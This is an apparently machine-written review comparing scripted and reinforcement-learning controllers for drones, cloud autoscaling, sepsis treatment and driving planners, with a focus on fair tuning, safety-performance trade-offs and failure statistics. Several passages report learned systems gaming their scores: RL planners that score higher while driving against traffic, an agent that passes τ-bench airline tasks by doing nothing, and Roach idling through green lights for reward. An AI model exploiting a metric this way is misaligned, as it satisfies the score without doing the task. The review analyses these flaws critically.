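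Even the 0.17-point lead is uncertain. A thousand flights measure a given policy's score to within about 0.05 points, but they don't show how much the score would change with a second training run. The paper gives neither the number of training runs nor the number of gain settings that Optuna tried. The search may also have stopped too early on the plain quadrotor, where the geometric controller scored lower than it did with the arm. Kunapuli and colleagues had expected the arm to handicap the controller, which steers the drone's centre of mass and not the arm's tip. Physical differences between the two vehicles could also explain the lower score.

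The study's plots of error over time help explain the mixed result. The RL policy removes the starting error sooner but then settles slightly off target. The geometric controller takes longer, but in a typical flight its error then shrinks to zero. Average error therefore favours the RL policy when the flight is short and the geometric controller when it is long. The score's loose tolerance also means that a small permanent offset is only lightly penalised, with 2 cm losing less than 0.4 of the 15 points. *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control* (2026) cites the study for this trade-off between recovery and steady error, which is probably the study's most reliable finding about the controllers themselves.

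For safety, the spread may matter more than the average. On the plain quadrotor, the geometric controller's position error had a mean of 0.158 m and a standard deviation of 0.20 m, while RL's standard deviation was 0.05 m. A few of the geometric controller's flights must have gone much worse than the rest. The plots show medians, which a few bad flights barely affect, and the paper doesn't report the number of crashes, so it's unclear whether these flights were slow recoveries or failures.

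### Catching a ball

Kunapuli and colleagues then tested a task where quick recovery is essential. Someone throws a ball, and the drone must move the tip of its arm to the right place before the ball comes down. They used controllers tuned to reach a hover from a distant start. One RL policy received the state of the arm's tip, and another received only the state of the drone's centre of mass, as the geometric controller does.

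| Time to catch | RL, arm tip | RL, centre of mass | Geometric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79 s | 65% | 72% | 30% |
| 1.09 s | 100% | 75% | 37% |
| 1.53 s | 100% | 85% | 49% |
| 1.99 s | 99% | 94% | 97% |

The difference nearly disappears when two seconds are available, but with about one second the better RL policy catches every ball while the script misses almost two in three. The centre-of-mass policy serves as a control. It still catches twice as many balls as the script at 1.09 seconds, so information about the tip explains only part of the lead. Kunapuli and colleagues suspect that the script's two-loop structure also limits how quickly it can move.

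Nobody tuned the geometric controller's gains for catching, so the table doesn't show the limit of what geometric control can do. Both controllers were tuned for hovering, which made the comparison equal, but the study's own argument about tuning data implies that it didn't test either at its best. With stiffer gains, the geometric controller might have caught more balls but held position less smoothly afterwards.

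### When the drone differs from its model

A real drone never quite matches its specification, so Kunapuli and colleagues varied the mass, inertia and thrust-to-weight ratio at random within a 20 per cent range. On the plain quadrotor, the RL policy trained under this variation scored 13.56, 0.64 below its score on the nominal drone. The geometric controller, tuned under the same variation, scored 12.16, a drop of 1.29. On the project page, they call the geometric controller the more robust of the two in this test, but in the paper's results the RL policy is more robust.

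The geometric formula multiplies its desired acceleration by an assumed mass, and no choice of its eight gains can correct that assumption for every drone. A drone 20 per cent heavier than the formula assumes hangs about 20 cm too low if $K_p$ is 10. Engineers have long corrected this by adding an integral term, which builds up until the sag is gone. Kunapuli and colleagues tested an integral term only as a replacement for feedforward, so part of RL's robustness advantage may come from the choice of scripted controller.

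A study of six non-learned controllers gives some support for this. Dao, Nguyen and Le (2026), in *How Tuning, Reference Preview, Actuator Modeling, and Fallback Policies Change Quadrotor Controller Comparisons*, flew simulated drones with randomised mass through a six-second sideways push. After tuning, a PID controller (a PD loop plus an integral term) had a mean position error of 0.231 m, compared with 0.341 m for a geometric controller without the integral term. The two share most of their position loop, and Dao and colleagues think the missing integral term is the likely reason for the difference.

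Another test reversed the result. Real motors have a maximum speed and take time to change speed, but a simple simulator leaves out both effects. Kunapuli and colleagues prepared controllers with and without these effects, then tested them all with the effects present.

| Controller | Prepared without motor effects | Prepared with motor effects |
|---|---|---|
| RL | 2.94 | 13.05 |
| Geometric | 12.71 | 12.60 |

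The position error of the RL policy trained in the simple simulator rose to 0.86 m, probably because the policy had learned to switch its commands abruptly between extremes, which real motors can't follow. The script's reward barely changed, although retuning cut its position error from 0.23 m to 0.18 m. An RL policy trained with the right physics outperformed both scripts, so the choice between RL and a script depends on how much an engineer trusts the simulator. Small errors in mass hurt the script more than the learned policy, but the learned policy performed very badly when its simulator left out a whole physical effect.

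### Follow-ups that count failures

These results all measure tracking error in simulation, without obstacles or wind, and the study reports no crash rate. A drone with an average error of 12 cm may be safe in an open field but unsafe beside a wall.

Huang's *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control* (2026) adopts the fairness rules of Kunapuli and colleagues and also counts crashes. A simulated 0.83 kg racing drone had to hover in several kinds of wind at 8 m/s. A PID controller with gains borrowed from a 27-gram drone crashed in every windy flight. A geometric controller with gains tuned for the racing drone never crashed, and PPO policies crashed in 0 to 14 per cent of flights, depending on the wind they were trained and tested in. A paper with only the PID baseline could have reported that PPO had cut crashes by at least 86 percentage points.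 Huang attributes the PID crashes to the borrowed gains and warns against taking them as evidence of a weakness in classical control.

The geometric controller also held position more accurately in wind, with errors of 0.14 to 0.16 m against 0.29 to 0.33 m for PPO, even though its gains came from a calm-air task. The difference in crash rates is less certain, because the best PPO policy crashed at most once in 50 flights under each condition, and even a controller with no crashes in 50 flights could have a true crash rate of 7 per cent. Huang also trained each policy for only a million steps, one two-hundredth of the number Kunapuli and colleagues used. He reports that training had levelled off, but a longer run or different PPO settings might still have produced a better policy.

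On the 27-gram drone, which had the correct PID gains, the PID controller crashed in 60 to 90 per cent of flights in 8 m/s turbulence. The learned policies crashed in 36 to 58 per cent, and the geometric controller in at most 10 per cent. Here the choice of scripted controller made more difference than the choice between scripted and learned control, and a comparison with PID alone would again have favoured learning.

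The clearest tuning gap comes from Filatov, Fedorov and Filatova (2026), in *Discrete Action Space as a Prerequisite for GRPO Convergence*. They trained a small language model to fly a simulated quadrotor by choosing among five sets of PID gains. It reached the target in all 210 test runs, while a PID controller with default settings did so in 62.9 per cent. When they raised the default controller's integral gain from 0.05 to 0.30, it also succeeded every time, so tuning accounted for the entire 37.1-point difference. One of the model's five sets already had that integral gain, so training had mainly taught it to choose among good scripts. Filatov and colleagues appear to have picked the better PID settings on the same scenarios they report, which could overstate the script's performance. But in another simulation with realistic sensor noise, even the default PID succeeded in every run, while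 the learned controller succeeded in 73 per cent.

Dao and colleagues tried 12, 24 and 48 settings for each controller. One of the four was a sliding-mode controller, which pushes back hard whenever its error leaves a narrow band. Twelve settings were enough to move it from last place to first, cutting its mean error from 1.105 m to 0.115 m, and larger searches changed little. But on fresh flights the winner depended on the range of the search as well as its size. When they limited one sliding-mode gain to the same relative range as the other parameters, the controller's error rose to 0.228 m, about the same as PID's. Two researchers who each report twelve trials per controller could therefore still disagree about which is best if they searched different ranges.

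*Rich State Observations Empower Reinforcement Learning to Surpass PID* (2025) reports that an RL policy balanced a ball on a drone better than carefully tuned PID controllers did. It attributes the lead to the policy's richer observations and rules out better tuning as the cause. Removing those observations would make the inputs equal, but it would also remove a practical benefit of learning, because a network can use extra measurements without someone writing a rule for each. Kunapuli and colleagues' treatment of waypoints suggests a reasonable compromise, which is to make the same information available to both controllers and let each use it as well as its design allows.

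A scripted controller can also go beyond eight fixed gains. *TACO* (2025) uses a learned prediction of performance to retune a geometric controller for the path ahead, and *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* (2025) adds a neural correction to a geometric controller. Both are hybrids, so their performance improvements come partly from the scripted controller.

None of the three studies with failure counts used real drones. *NanoBench* (2026) provides flight data for a PID and a geometric controller on a very small real drone, but it tests learned controllers only offline and warns that the offline and flight results aren't comparable. The equal-terms result still needs a test in which both kinds of controller fly the same hardware.

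### A protocol for equal terms

Kunapuli and colleagues ask for the same objective, tuning data and information on both sides. Dao and colleagues' reporting checklist adds the tuning effort and the failure counts. Combined with the advice on seeds and fresh trials from the previous section, this gives a short protocol:

- Write down one objective and optimise both controllers on it.
- Tune both on the kind of task in the test, with the same starting conditions and the same simulated physics.
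- Make the same information available to both, including any knowledge of the path ahead.
- Report how many settings the script's search tried and over what range, and how many steps and seeds the agent's training used.
- Choose the final settings on one set of trials and report results on another.
- Give failure counts with confidence intervals before average errors.
- Test both again with the wrong mass, unfamiliar weather or missing physics.

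## Scoring safety and performance together

A controller can fail less often without getting better at its task. A car that keeps a three-second gap to the vehicle ahead will have fewer rear-end collisions than one that keeps a one-second gap, and a parked car will have none. So when a learned agent crashes less often than a script, it may have learned to handle difficult situations, or it may just drive more slowly. The difference matters because a script can also be made to drive more slowly by changing a single number.

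### The safety-performance frontier

Most scripts have a parameter that sets how cautious they are, such as the time gap $T$ in IDM or the target for processor use in the Kubernetes rule. Suppose an engineer runs the script at many values $c$ of this parameter and records the violations $V(c)$ and a performance measure $C(c)$, such as money spent, travel time or tracking error, where lower is better. One pair $(V, C)$ dominates another if it is no worse on either measure and better on at least one. The pairs that no other attainable pair dominates make up the safety-performance frontier, which runs from risky settings with low $C$ to safe settings with high $C$.

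A trained agent usually gives only one pair of performance and violation scores. To compare the script with it, the engineer adjusts $c$ until the script performs as well as the agent, then compares their violations. Matching violations and comparing performance works equally well. If the script has just as few violations at matched performance, training has achieved no more than a more cautious setting of $c$ would. If the agent still has fewer, it is doing something the script can't do at any value of $c$. The engineer should choose $c$ on one set of trials and make the comparison on another.

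Tracing the agent's own frontier takes more work because each new point normally needs new training runs. Researchers can get new points by changing the penalty for violations in the reward, or by setting a fixed limit on violations, as constrained optimisation does. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) avoids the retraining by giving its driving agent the reward weights as an input, so researchers can change the agent's behaviour at test time.

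The frontier between two measured settings can never be worse than the straight line joining them, because a company can mix the two. If it used a cheap setting on half its days and a cautious one on the other half, it would get the average of the two costs and the average of the two violation counts.

A performance score can't replace a safety score, or vice versa. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that, in simulated medical treatment, policies that treat the illness more effectively are not necessarily safer.

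### A threshold rule against six RL algorithms

RLScale-Bench, Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, shows how much can remain uncertain without a sweep. Six RL algorithms control the number of copies of a simulated service, adding or removing up to two every 15 seconds. Zhang and colleagues trained five agents per algorithm on randomly drifting traffic, then tested them on that pattern and five others. A violation is a step in which responses are too slow or more than 5 per cent of requests fail. The table gives the results for bursty traffic.

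| Controller | Cost relative to the rule | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG (always one copy) | 0.44 | 125.0 |
| Threshold rule, 70% target | 1.00 | 30.0 |
| DQN | 1.16 | 17.4 |
| PPO | 1.24 | 13.7 |
| SAC | 1.48 | 8.1 |
| A2C | 1.52 | 12.4 |
| Random changes | 2.36 | 33.4 |
| Two TD3 agents (probably always ten copies) | about 4.5 | 0 |

The last row is inferred from TD3's averages. On every changing traffic pattern, TD3's mean violation count is three-fifths of DDPG's, and its spread matches what three agents with DDPG's count and two with no violations would produce. The costs imply that those two agents ran about ten copies, the maximum. It looks as though three TD3 agents stayed at the minimum, two stayed at the maximum, and none learned to respond to traffic, although Zhang and colleagues describe some of them as functional.

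PPO had 54 per cent fewer violations than the rule at 24 per cent higher cost. The standard deviation across its five agents was 5.6, so variation between seeds doesn't explain the difference. But the two controllers are not equally cautious, and Zhang and colleagues ran the rule only at its default 70 per cent target, so nobody knows how it performs at PPO's cost. Mixing the default rule with the policy of always running ten copies would give about 28 violations at that cost, so a script can do at least that well. PPO had 14, and it is not known whether the rule could match that with a lower target.

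Judging by the simulator's published formula, a lower target could help a lot. Processor use is 5 per cent plus 0.7 percentage points for each request per minute that a copy handles. In the sudden-spike test, traffic jumps from 80 requests a minute to 240. At 80, a single copy runs at 61 per cent, so the default rule keeps only one, and the spike demands 173 per cent of its capacity. With a 60 per cent target, the rule would already have two copies running, and the same spike would take them to 89 per cent. The extra copy costs money in quiet periods, and testing a range of targets would show whether it costs more or less than PPO's cautious approach.

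On constant traffic, the rule's default target may be too cautious. One copy runs at about 75 per cent there, so the rule adds a second. DDPG's agents never added one, and they averaged 0.9 violations at half the cost. Zhang and colleagues can call the rule cheapest on all six traffic patterns only because they exclude algorithms that average 100 or more violations. The exclusion is sensible overall, since DDPG performed terribly once traffic changed. On constant traffic, though, a target of 85 per cent would probably have made the rule nearly as cheap as DDPG.

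The rule did better on the other patterns than the paper's summary suggests. According to the abstract, it trails the best RL agents on bursty traffic and sudden spikes, but in the results table it had 15.0 violations on sudden spikes, while the best RL algorithm, SAC, had 18.9 at almost twice the cost. If DDPG and TD3 are left out, the rule matched or beat every RL algorithm on both measures in four of the six patterns. On drifting traffic, SAC cut violations from 10.8 to 1.9 for 28 per cent more money, and PPO was worse than the rule on both measures. RL therefore has a clear advantage mainly on bursty traffic, and even there only over one setting of the rule.

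The agents could also have performed better with longer or more varied training. They trained for 50,000 steps, or about 208 hours of simulated traffic, and all of that traffic was drifting, so bursts and spikes were new to them at test time. Zhang and colleagues accept that longer training may narrow the gap between the algorithms. Because the benchmark used only one setting of the rule and one short training budget, it doesn't establish the best trade-offs between safety and performance that the script or the agents could achieve.

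The violation counts are inconsistent with the stated episode length. An episode has 240 steps and each violation is one step, so no episode can contain more than 240 violations, yet DDPG has 988.6 on steadily rising traffic. Adding up several episodes could give a total that large, but the total would be a whole number, and the rule's count on drifting traffic was 10.8 in all five runs. If the figures are averages over episodes, some episodes must have been at least 989 steps long, about four times the stated length. The costs are also inconsistent with the stated price of one cent per copy per step. At that price, one copy costs 2.40 dollars over 240 steps, but the table lists 0.0011 dollars.

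Ratios between controllers should still hold if every controller went through the same calculation, but the trade-off between cost and violations depends on the number of steps. The reward penalizes one violation as much as running 100 copies for one step. Over 240 steps, always running ten copies, the most wasteful possible policy, would cost about 18.50 dollars more than the default rule but avoid 30 violations worth a dollar each, so it would score better. Over 989 steps, it would cost 76 dollars more and score worse than the rule.

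### What a composite score trades away

A benchmark that combines both measures into one score fixes a rate of exchange between safety and performance, which readers rarely see. nuPlan's closed-loop score multiplies a set of penalties by a weighted average:

$$\text{score} = \underbrace{(\text{collision} \times \text{road} \times \text{direction} \times \text{minimum progress})}_{\text{penalties}} \times \frac{5\,P + 5\,T + 4\,L + 2\,C}{16}$$

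Here $P$ is progress relative to the human expert, $T$ is time to collision, $L$ is compliance with the speed limit and $C$ is comfort. *CaRL* (2025) gives the weights. According to *Driving is a Game* (2025), $T$ is 1 if the car always stays more than 0.95 seconds from a collision and 0 otherwise, and the minimum-progress penalty is 0 if the car makes less than a fifth of the expert's progress. The collision penalty has three levels. According to *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), hitting a vehicle or pedestrian gives 0 and hitting a single object gives 0.5, but only when the planner should have been able to prevent the collision.

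Some invented rides show what these rules imply.

| Ride, otherwise perfect | Score |
|---|---|
| Uncomfortable | 0.88 |
| Covers exactly a fifth of the expert's progress | 0.75 |
| Full progress, but once within 0.95 seconds of a collision | 0.69 |
| Hits one object, such as a traffic cone | at most 0.50 |
| Hits a pedestrian | 0 |
| Covers slightly less than a fifth of the expert's progress | 0 |

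A car that drives at a fifth of the expert's pace scores higher than one that keeps up but has a single close call. In an average over many scenarios, eight uncomfortable rides lower the score as much as one in which the car hits a pedestrian. A benchmark has to choose some weighting, and this one may be reasonable for ranking planners, but few people would accept it as a standard for allowing cars on the road.

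Publishing the components of a composite score shows how a planner trades one against another. *nuPlan-R* (2025), a variant of nuPlan with more realistic traffic, reports two numbers in addition to the composite. The first is the share of scenarios with a score above zero, roughly those without a major failure. The second is the share in which every core component exceeds 0.5, so a planner can't make up for poor comfort with fast progress.

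People can also build a controller to fit a known formula. At every step, the scripted planner PDM-Closed generates candidate paths, simulates each one, scores them with a function much like nuPlan's own, and follows the best. Dauner and colleagues found that this raised IDM's score from 76–77 to 92–93. Researchers can fit a learned agent to the formula through its reward. *CaRL* changed its agent's reward to match nuPlan's weights, doubled its training to a billion samples, and reached 93.12 in reactive traffic. Wu and colleagues list the ordinary version of the agent at 90.60. Because the reward and the amount of training both changed, the improvement of about 2.5 points can't be credited to the reward alone.

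Fitting both controllers to the score puts them on equal terms because it gives them the same objective, but it also makes the score weaker evidence about anything it leaves out. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) measured how much such a score can miss. They worked mainly with NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores four-second driving plans with a formula similar to nuPlan's.

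NAVSIM's original score gives no weight to driving on the correct side of the road. Zhu, Qu and colleagues built 42 matched pairs of plans that differed mainly in direction. The wrong-way plans travelled almost nine metres against the traffic on average, but their scores differed from those of the correct plans by about 0.00002. Reinforcement learning raised the scores of two versions of a planner called ReCogDrive but made them comply less with the correct driving direction. Another planner, NoRD, improved on both measures.

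Pass-or-fail thresholds also hide differences. Planners failed NAVSIM's comfort test in only 0.14 per cent of evaluations, so it added nearly the same amount to every planner's score. On nuPlan, the planner Plan-R1 gained 6.7 points in reactive traffic after RL. Its sharpest changes in forward acceleration became more severe, but its pass-or-fail comfort term fell by only 0.9 points.

The most troubling finding is that a planner's result can depend on the software that turns its plan into motion. NAVSIM passes each plan to a scripted tracking controller, which steers a simulated car along it and smooths out abrupt maneuvers. Zhu, Qu and colleagues ran the same planners in a closed-loop simulator, both with this tracker and with a playback mode that puts the car exactly at the planned positions. Switching between the two reversed the result for Qwen-Drive, another planner trained first by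 imitation and then by RL.

| Qwen-Drive, 288 scenes | Score with tracker | Road departures with tracker | Score with playback | Road departures with playback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 0.697 | 66 | 0.787 | 26 |
| After RL | 0.834 | 27 | 0.398 | 111 |

Both ReCogDrive versions also reversed, while NoRD and a planner called TOAD improved in both modes. The study doesn't establish exactly why the reversals happen, but it suggests that the tracker may filter out erratic requests that would otherwise carry the car off the road. If so, part of the safety reported for a learned planner comes from the scripted tracker underneath it, and researchers comparing it with a scripted planner should report which tracker each one used.

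### Policies with no skill

A reader can't tell how poor a score of 40 out of 100 is without knowing what a controller with no skill would score. Trivial policies, such as doing nothing, acting at random, always braking or always spending the maximum, provide that reference point. They take almost no computation to run.

nuPlan uses a minimum-progress penalty to catch a car that stands still. The collision component alone would rarely penalize such a car, because a stationary car is rarely at fault. However, *CaRL* points out that when the surrounding cars only replay their recordings, they can drive into a stopped car in the simulator.

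*Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes nuPlan's baselines, includes a planner that drives straight ahead at constant speed and slows down only when it exceeds its maximum speed. It scored 0.37 in reactive traffic. A neural network that plans from an image of the scene scored 0.46, and IDM scored 0.76. The network's score is more than half of IDM's, but its improvement over the straight-line planner is less than a quarter of IDM's improvement.

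Wu and colleagues measure how closely simulated traffic resembles real traffic. Road users that never move score 0.501, and recordings of real ones score 0.722. Their own agents score 0.632, which is 88 per cent of the real score but only 59 per cent of the way from the stationary score to the real one.

An agent that does nothing can even outscore a learned one. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined τ-bench, which tests whether language-model agents can handle customer requests for an airline and a shop. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes, and the benchmark counts them as solved if the agent leaves the database unchanged. An agent that returns an empty answer therefore passes all of these, which make up 38 per cent of the airline tasks. An agent based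 on OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 35 per cent of the airline tasks.

The result is specific to the airline half, since doing nothing passes only 6 per cent of the shop tasks. The impossible requests are still reasonable tests, because an agent that refuses a forbidden change has behaved safely. The problem is that an agent that did nothing gets the same credit as one that checked the rules. Reporting the possible and impossible tasks separately would show the difference, because an agent that does nothing would score 0 on the possible tasks and 100 on the impossible ones.

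Trivial policies can also expose a faulty method of evaluation. In medicine, nobody can let an untested policy treat patients, so researchers estimate its value from hospital records. One common estimator, weighted importance sampling, gives more weight to past patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy would have done:

$$\hat V = \frac{\sum_i \rho_i G_i}{\sum_i \rho_i}, \qquad \rho_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_D(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

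$G_i$ is patient $i$'s total reward, and $\rho_i$ compares how likely the new policy $\pi$ and the doctors' estimated policy $\pi_D$ were to choose the treatments $a_t$ that the patient received in states $s_t$.

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reassessment*, compared four RL algorithms with naive policies and doctors' decisions for treating intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, a policy chooses one of 25 combinations of fluids and a drug that raises blood pressure. With a reward based on a standard clinical risk score, the doctors' treatment scored −4.39 (closer to zero is better), while a policy that picks doses at random scored −3.84. The random policy also beat three of the four RL algorithms, and another naive policy scored −3.78, slightly better than all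 four.

Luo and colleagues expect experienced doctors to outperform naive policies, so they take the result as a sign that the estimator is unreliable, not that hospitals should choose doses at random. The formula shows one way it can fail. A random policy gives each combination a probability of 0.04. If the model of the doctors gives a recorded treatment a probability of 0.002, that one decision multiplies the patient's weight by 20, and two such decisions multiply it by 400. A handful of unusual patients can then determine the estimate. Luo and colleagues also found that the model's errors tend to be largest where its probabilities are smallest.

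Under a different estimator, called doubly robust, the policy of giving every patient the maximum doses ranked second of ten. Neither warning sign would have appeared in a paper that compared only RL algorithms with doctors.

### Counting rare failures

Even a perfect measure of safety needs enough trials. Suppose a controller has no failures in $n$ independent trials. If its true failure rate were $p$, the chance of that would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives an upper limit on the rate of about

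$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A run of 300 trials without a failure is consistent with a failure rate of up to 1 per cent. Showing that a controller fails less than once in 100,000 trials takes about 300,000 trials without a failure.

Comparing two controllers takes more trials than bounding one. For failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level requires roughly

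$$n \approx 7.85\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

trials for each controller. Telling a rate of 1 per cent from one of 0.5 per cent takes about 4,700 trials a side. Halving the failure rate would be a large safety improvement, yet a benchmark with 1,000 or so scenarios would usually fail to detect it.

val14, the usual validation set for nuPlan, has 1,118 scenarios. At that size, the chance of detecting a fall from 1 to 0.5 per cent is only about 28 per cent. In reactive traffic on val14, Wu and colleagues report no-at-fault-collision scores of 97.90 for PDM-Closed and 99.02 for TerraZero, their own planner trained purely by RL. The difference looks small, but it means that TerraZero lost less than half as many points.

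Each scenario is worth one point, and hitting a single object loses only half of it, so these scores are not quite collision rates. PDM-Closed lost 23.5 points and TerraZero lost 11. That means PDM-Closed had at-fault collisions in 24 to 47 scenarios and TerraZero in 11 to 22, depending on how many lost only half a point. Greater caution doesn't seem to explain the gap, since TerraZero also scored higher on progress, 92.91 against 90.26.

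Suppose nearly all the collisions carried a full-point penalty, so that the counts are 24 and 11. A test that treats the two sets of results as separate samples gives a p-value of about 0.04, so equally safe planners would differ by at least this much about 4 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence, but the test ignores the useful fact that both planners drove the same scenarios.

McNemar's test compares two planners run on the same scenarios. It counts only the scenarios in which exactly one planner crashes, because those in which both crash or neither does don't help to separate them. If the planners were equally safe, each would be equally likely to be the one that crashes in any counted scenario. The result depends on how many collisions the planners share.

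| Scenarios where both crash | Only PDM-Closed crashes | Only TerraZero crashes | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 11 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 18 | 5 | 0.01 |
| 11 | 13 | 0 | 0.0002 |

The same published averages could therefore be weak or very strong evidence. A list of outcomes for each scenario would show which, and would also identify the half-point collisions. In the least favourable case, the planners crashed in 24 and 22 scenarios, and TerraZero leads almost entirely because it hit objects rather than road users.

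Pairing can save a lot of simulation. In the earlier example of 1 against 0.5 per cent, if the safer controller fails only in scenarios where the other also fails, about 1,600 shared scenarios are enough, instead of 4,700 for each controller. If their failures are unrelated, pairing hardly helps.

Wu and colleagues tested a single saved copy of their network on 1,118 scenarios, which Patterson and colleagues would liken to running one rat through 1,118 mazes. The test can show that this copy is safer than PDM-Closed, which may be enough for a company that plans to install it. Showing that the training method produces safer planners would require several training runs, each tested in the same way, no matter how many scenarios the test includes.

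The scenarios may also be less independent than the formulas assume, because several can come from the same recorded drive and share its roads and traffic. To account for this, Zhu, Qu and colleagues compute intervals twice, first by resampling individual scenes and then by resampling whole recordings. They also apply Holm's correction, which requires smaller p-values when a study makes many comparisons. Even in a table that compared a new planner with just two others, a smallest p-value of 0.04 would no longer count as significant.

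## Driving planners on the standard simulators

Much of the published evidence on scripted and learned driving planners comes from Val14, a set of 1,118 nuPlan scenarios with up to 100 from each of 14 types, such as starting a left turn or waiting for a pedestrian. Each scenario lasts 15 seconds. Every planner gets perfect perception and a detailed map.

In reactive traffic, where the other cars respond to the planner's car, the scripted planner PDM-Closed became the top scorer in 2023. Planners trained by RL outscored it in 2025. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) presented a hybrid planner, built from a script and a neural network, that scored 0.01 points below TerraZero, the RL planner of Wu and colleagues. *DriveZero* (2026) has since reported higher scores than either.

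| Planner | Date of result | Kind | Reactive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanCNN | 2023 | imitation | 72 |
| IDM | 2023 | scripted | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | 2023 | scripted | 92.13 |
| CaRL | 2025 | RL | 90.60 |
| CaRL, reward matched to the score | 2025 | RL | 93.12 |
| Gigaflow | 2025 | RL | 93.8 |
| Mosaic | April 2026 | hybrid | 94.18 |
| TerraZero | July 2026 | RL | 94.19 |
| DriveZero, one self-play version | September 2026 | RL | at least 94.48 |

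A hundredth of a point on this scale equals about a tenth of one scenario, so TerraZero and Mosaic are tied. TerraZero leads PDM-Closed by 2.06 points, equivalent to turning 23 complete failures into perfect drives.

### How PDM-Closed plans

PDM-Closed wraps IDM in a short planning routine.

1. **Centreline.** The planner searches the map's network of lanes for a route and takes the middle of those lanes as its path.
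2. **Forecast.** It assumes that every other road user will keep the same speed and direction for the next eight seconds.
3. **Proposals.** It runs IDM with five desired speeds, from 20 to 100 per cent of the speed limit. It pairs each speed with three paths, one along the centreline and one a metre to either side, which makes 15 proposals.
4. **Simulation.** It drives a model car along each proposal for four seconds, using the same tracking controller and vehicle model as nuPlan.
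5. **Scoring.** It scores each simulated drive for traffic rules, progress and comfort, and counts any collision with the forecast positions of other road users.
6. **Selection.** It follows the proposal with the highest score.
7. **Emergency brake.** If even that proposal leads to a collision within two seconds, it brakes instead.

The forecast is crude because it assumes cars drive straight on through bends, but the planner redoes it at every step and so uses each forecast only briefly. Dauner and colleagues removed parts of the routine one at a time. The reactive score fell from 92 to 89 without the sideways offsets, to 88 without the range of speeds, and to 86 without the forecasts. Each version still beat plain IDM by at least nine points, so the gain doesn't depend on any single part.

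PDM-Closed can't change lanes. Dauner and colleagues explain that attempts often ended in a collision while the car was between two lanes, which nuPlan penalises heavily. *RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the planner also chooses its route only once, at the start, and can't revise it if something blocks the road.

### Good predictions and bad driving

The 2023 results looked very different depending on whether the planners drove the car or only predicted what the human driver would do.

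| Planner | Kind | Closed loop, reactive | Open loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | scripted | 92 | 42 |
| IDM | scripted | 77 | 38 |
| PlanCNN | imitation | 72 | 64 |
| GC-PGP | imitation | 55 | 83 |
| PDM-Open | imitation | 54 | 86 |
| Urban Driver | imitation | 50 | 82 |

The three planners with the highest open-loop scores had the three lowest closed-loop scores. PDM-Open, which came first in open loop, is a small network whose only inputs are the centreline and the car's own recent motion. It has no information about other road users and so can't detect a pedestrian, which is a good reason not to treat the open-loop score as a measure of safety.

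Imitation learners drift because their small errors feed into their next inputs. Dauner and colleagues tested a version of PDM-Open without the centreline. With only the car's current state as input, its driving score in reactive traffic was 51. Adding the previous two seconds of motion raised its open-loop score from 69 to 72 but cut its driving score to 38. Human drivers mostly carry on with what they were doing, so in a recording the car's past motion helps predict its future motion. When the network drives, the past motion includes its own mistakes, and it continues those too. PlanCNN doesn't receive the car's own state, and Dauner and colleagues think this may be why it drove better than the other imitation learners.

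They also built a hybrid that adds a network's corrections to the path from PDM-Closed. nuPlan's tracking controller uses only the first two seconds of a path, so corrections after that point can't affect the driving. When the network corrected only the later part of the path, the hybrid kept PDM-Closed's driving score of 92 and raised its open-loop score from 42 to 84. When the network could correct the whole path, the open-loop score rose to 87, but the driving score fell to 58.

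An early version of this hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan competition against 24 other teams. The final score averaged one open-loop and two closed-loop scores, so the network raised it by predicting the human driver's path, although it had no influence on where the car went.

### Two favours to the script

PDM-Closed chooses its path using a near copy of nuPlan's scoring formula. According to Ghosh and colleagues, the planner's version has the same eight terms, but includes driving direction in the weighted sum instead of treating it as a penalty. The imitation learners were trained only to match a recording, so their training did not use the formula. By the standard of the quadrotor study, the comparison was unequal, this time in favour of the script.

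Later learned planners scored higher when their plans were checked in a similar way to PDM-Closed's. *CaRL* reports that PLUTO, an imitation learner that proposes several paths, scored 78.0 in reactive traffic when it chose among them itself and 89.7 when PDM-Closed's simulation and scoring made the choice. Le Large and colleagues list a similar improvement for Diffusion Planner, from 82.4 to 92.9 with added refinement. Checking plans therefore raised the two planners' scores by 10 to 12 points, compared with PDM-Closed's 20-point lead over PlanCNN in 2023. A good part of that lead probably came from generating several options and testing them against the score, which a learned planner can also do.

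A scripted planner is supposed to contain a scoring formula written by people, so PDM-Closed's design seems defensible to me, but the comparison with pure imitation is still unequal.

The reactive test's traffic also gave the scripted planners an advantage, because IDM drives the surrounding cars by the same rule that IDM and PDM-Closed use. This can't explain the 2023 ranking, since the order was the same when the other cars replayed their recordings. But it seems to exaggerate the script's lead over stronger imitation learners. In *CaRL*'s tests, PDM-Closed beat Diffusion Planner by 3.2 points with replayed traffic and by 9.4 with IDM traffic.

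Diffusion Planner was trained on recordings in which nobody drives like IDM. IDM cars stick to the centre of their lane and often block the road, and most of the points the planner lost were for progress.

The reactive test's score for human driving is also misleading. A replay of the human driver's path scores 80, well below PDM-Closed, because the replayed car can't respond when the IDM traffic departs from the recording. In replayed traffic, with an accurate tracking controller, the human path scores 96.2 and PDM-Closed 92.8.

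### How reinforcement learning caught up

An RL agent trains in closed loop, so it experiences the consequences of its errors and can learn to recover from them. Early RL planners still drove poorly. *CaRL* attributes much of this to their rewards, which summed separate terms for speed, position and heading, each measured against a target from a hand-written rule. Roach, for example, earned the full speed reward for standing still at a red light. During training it sometimes learned to wait through the green light as well, because it would collect more of this reward when the light turned red again.

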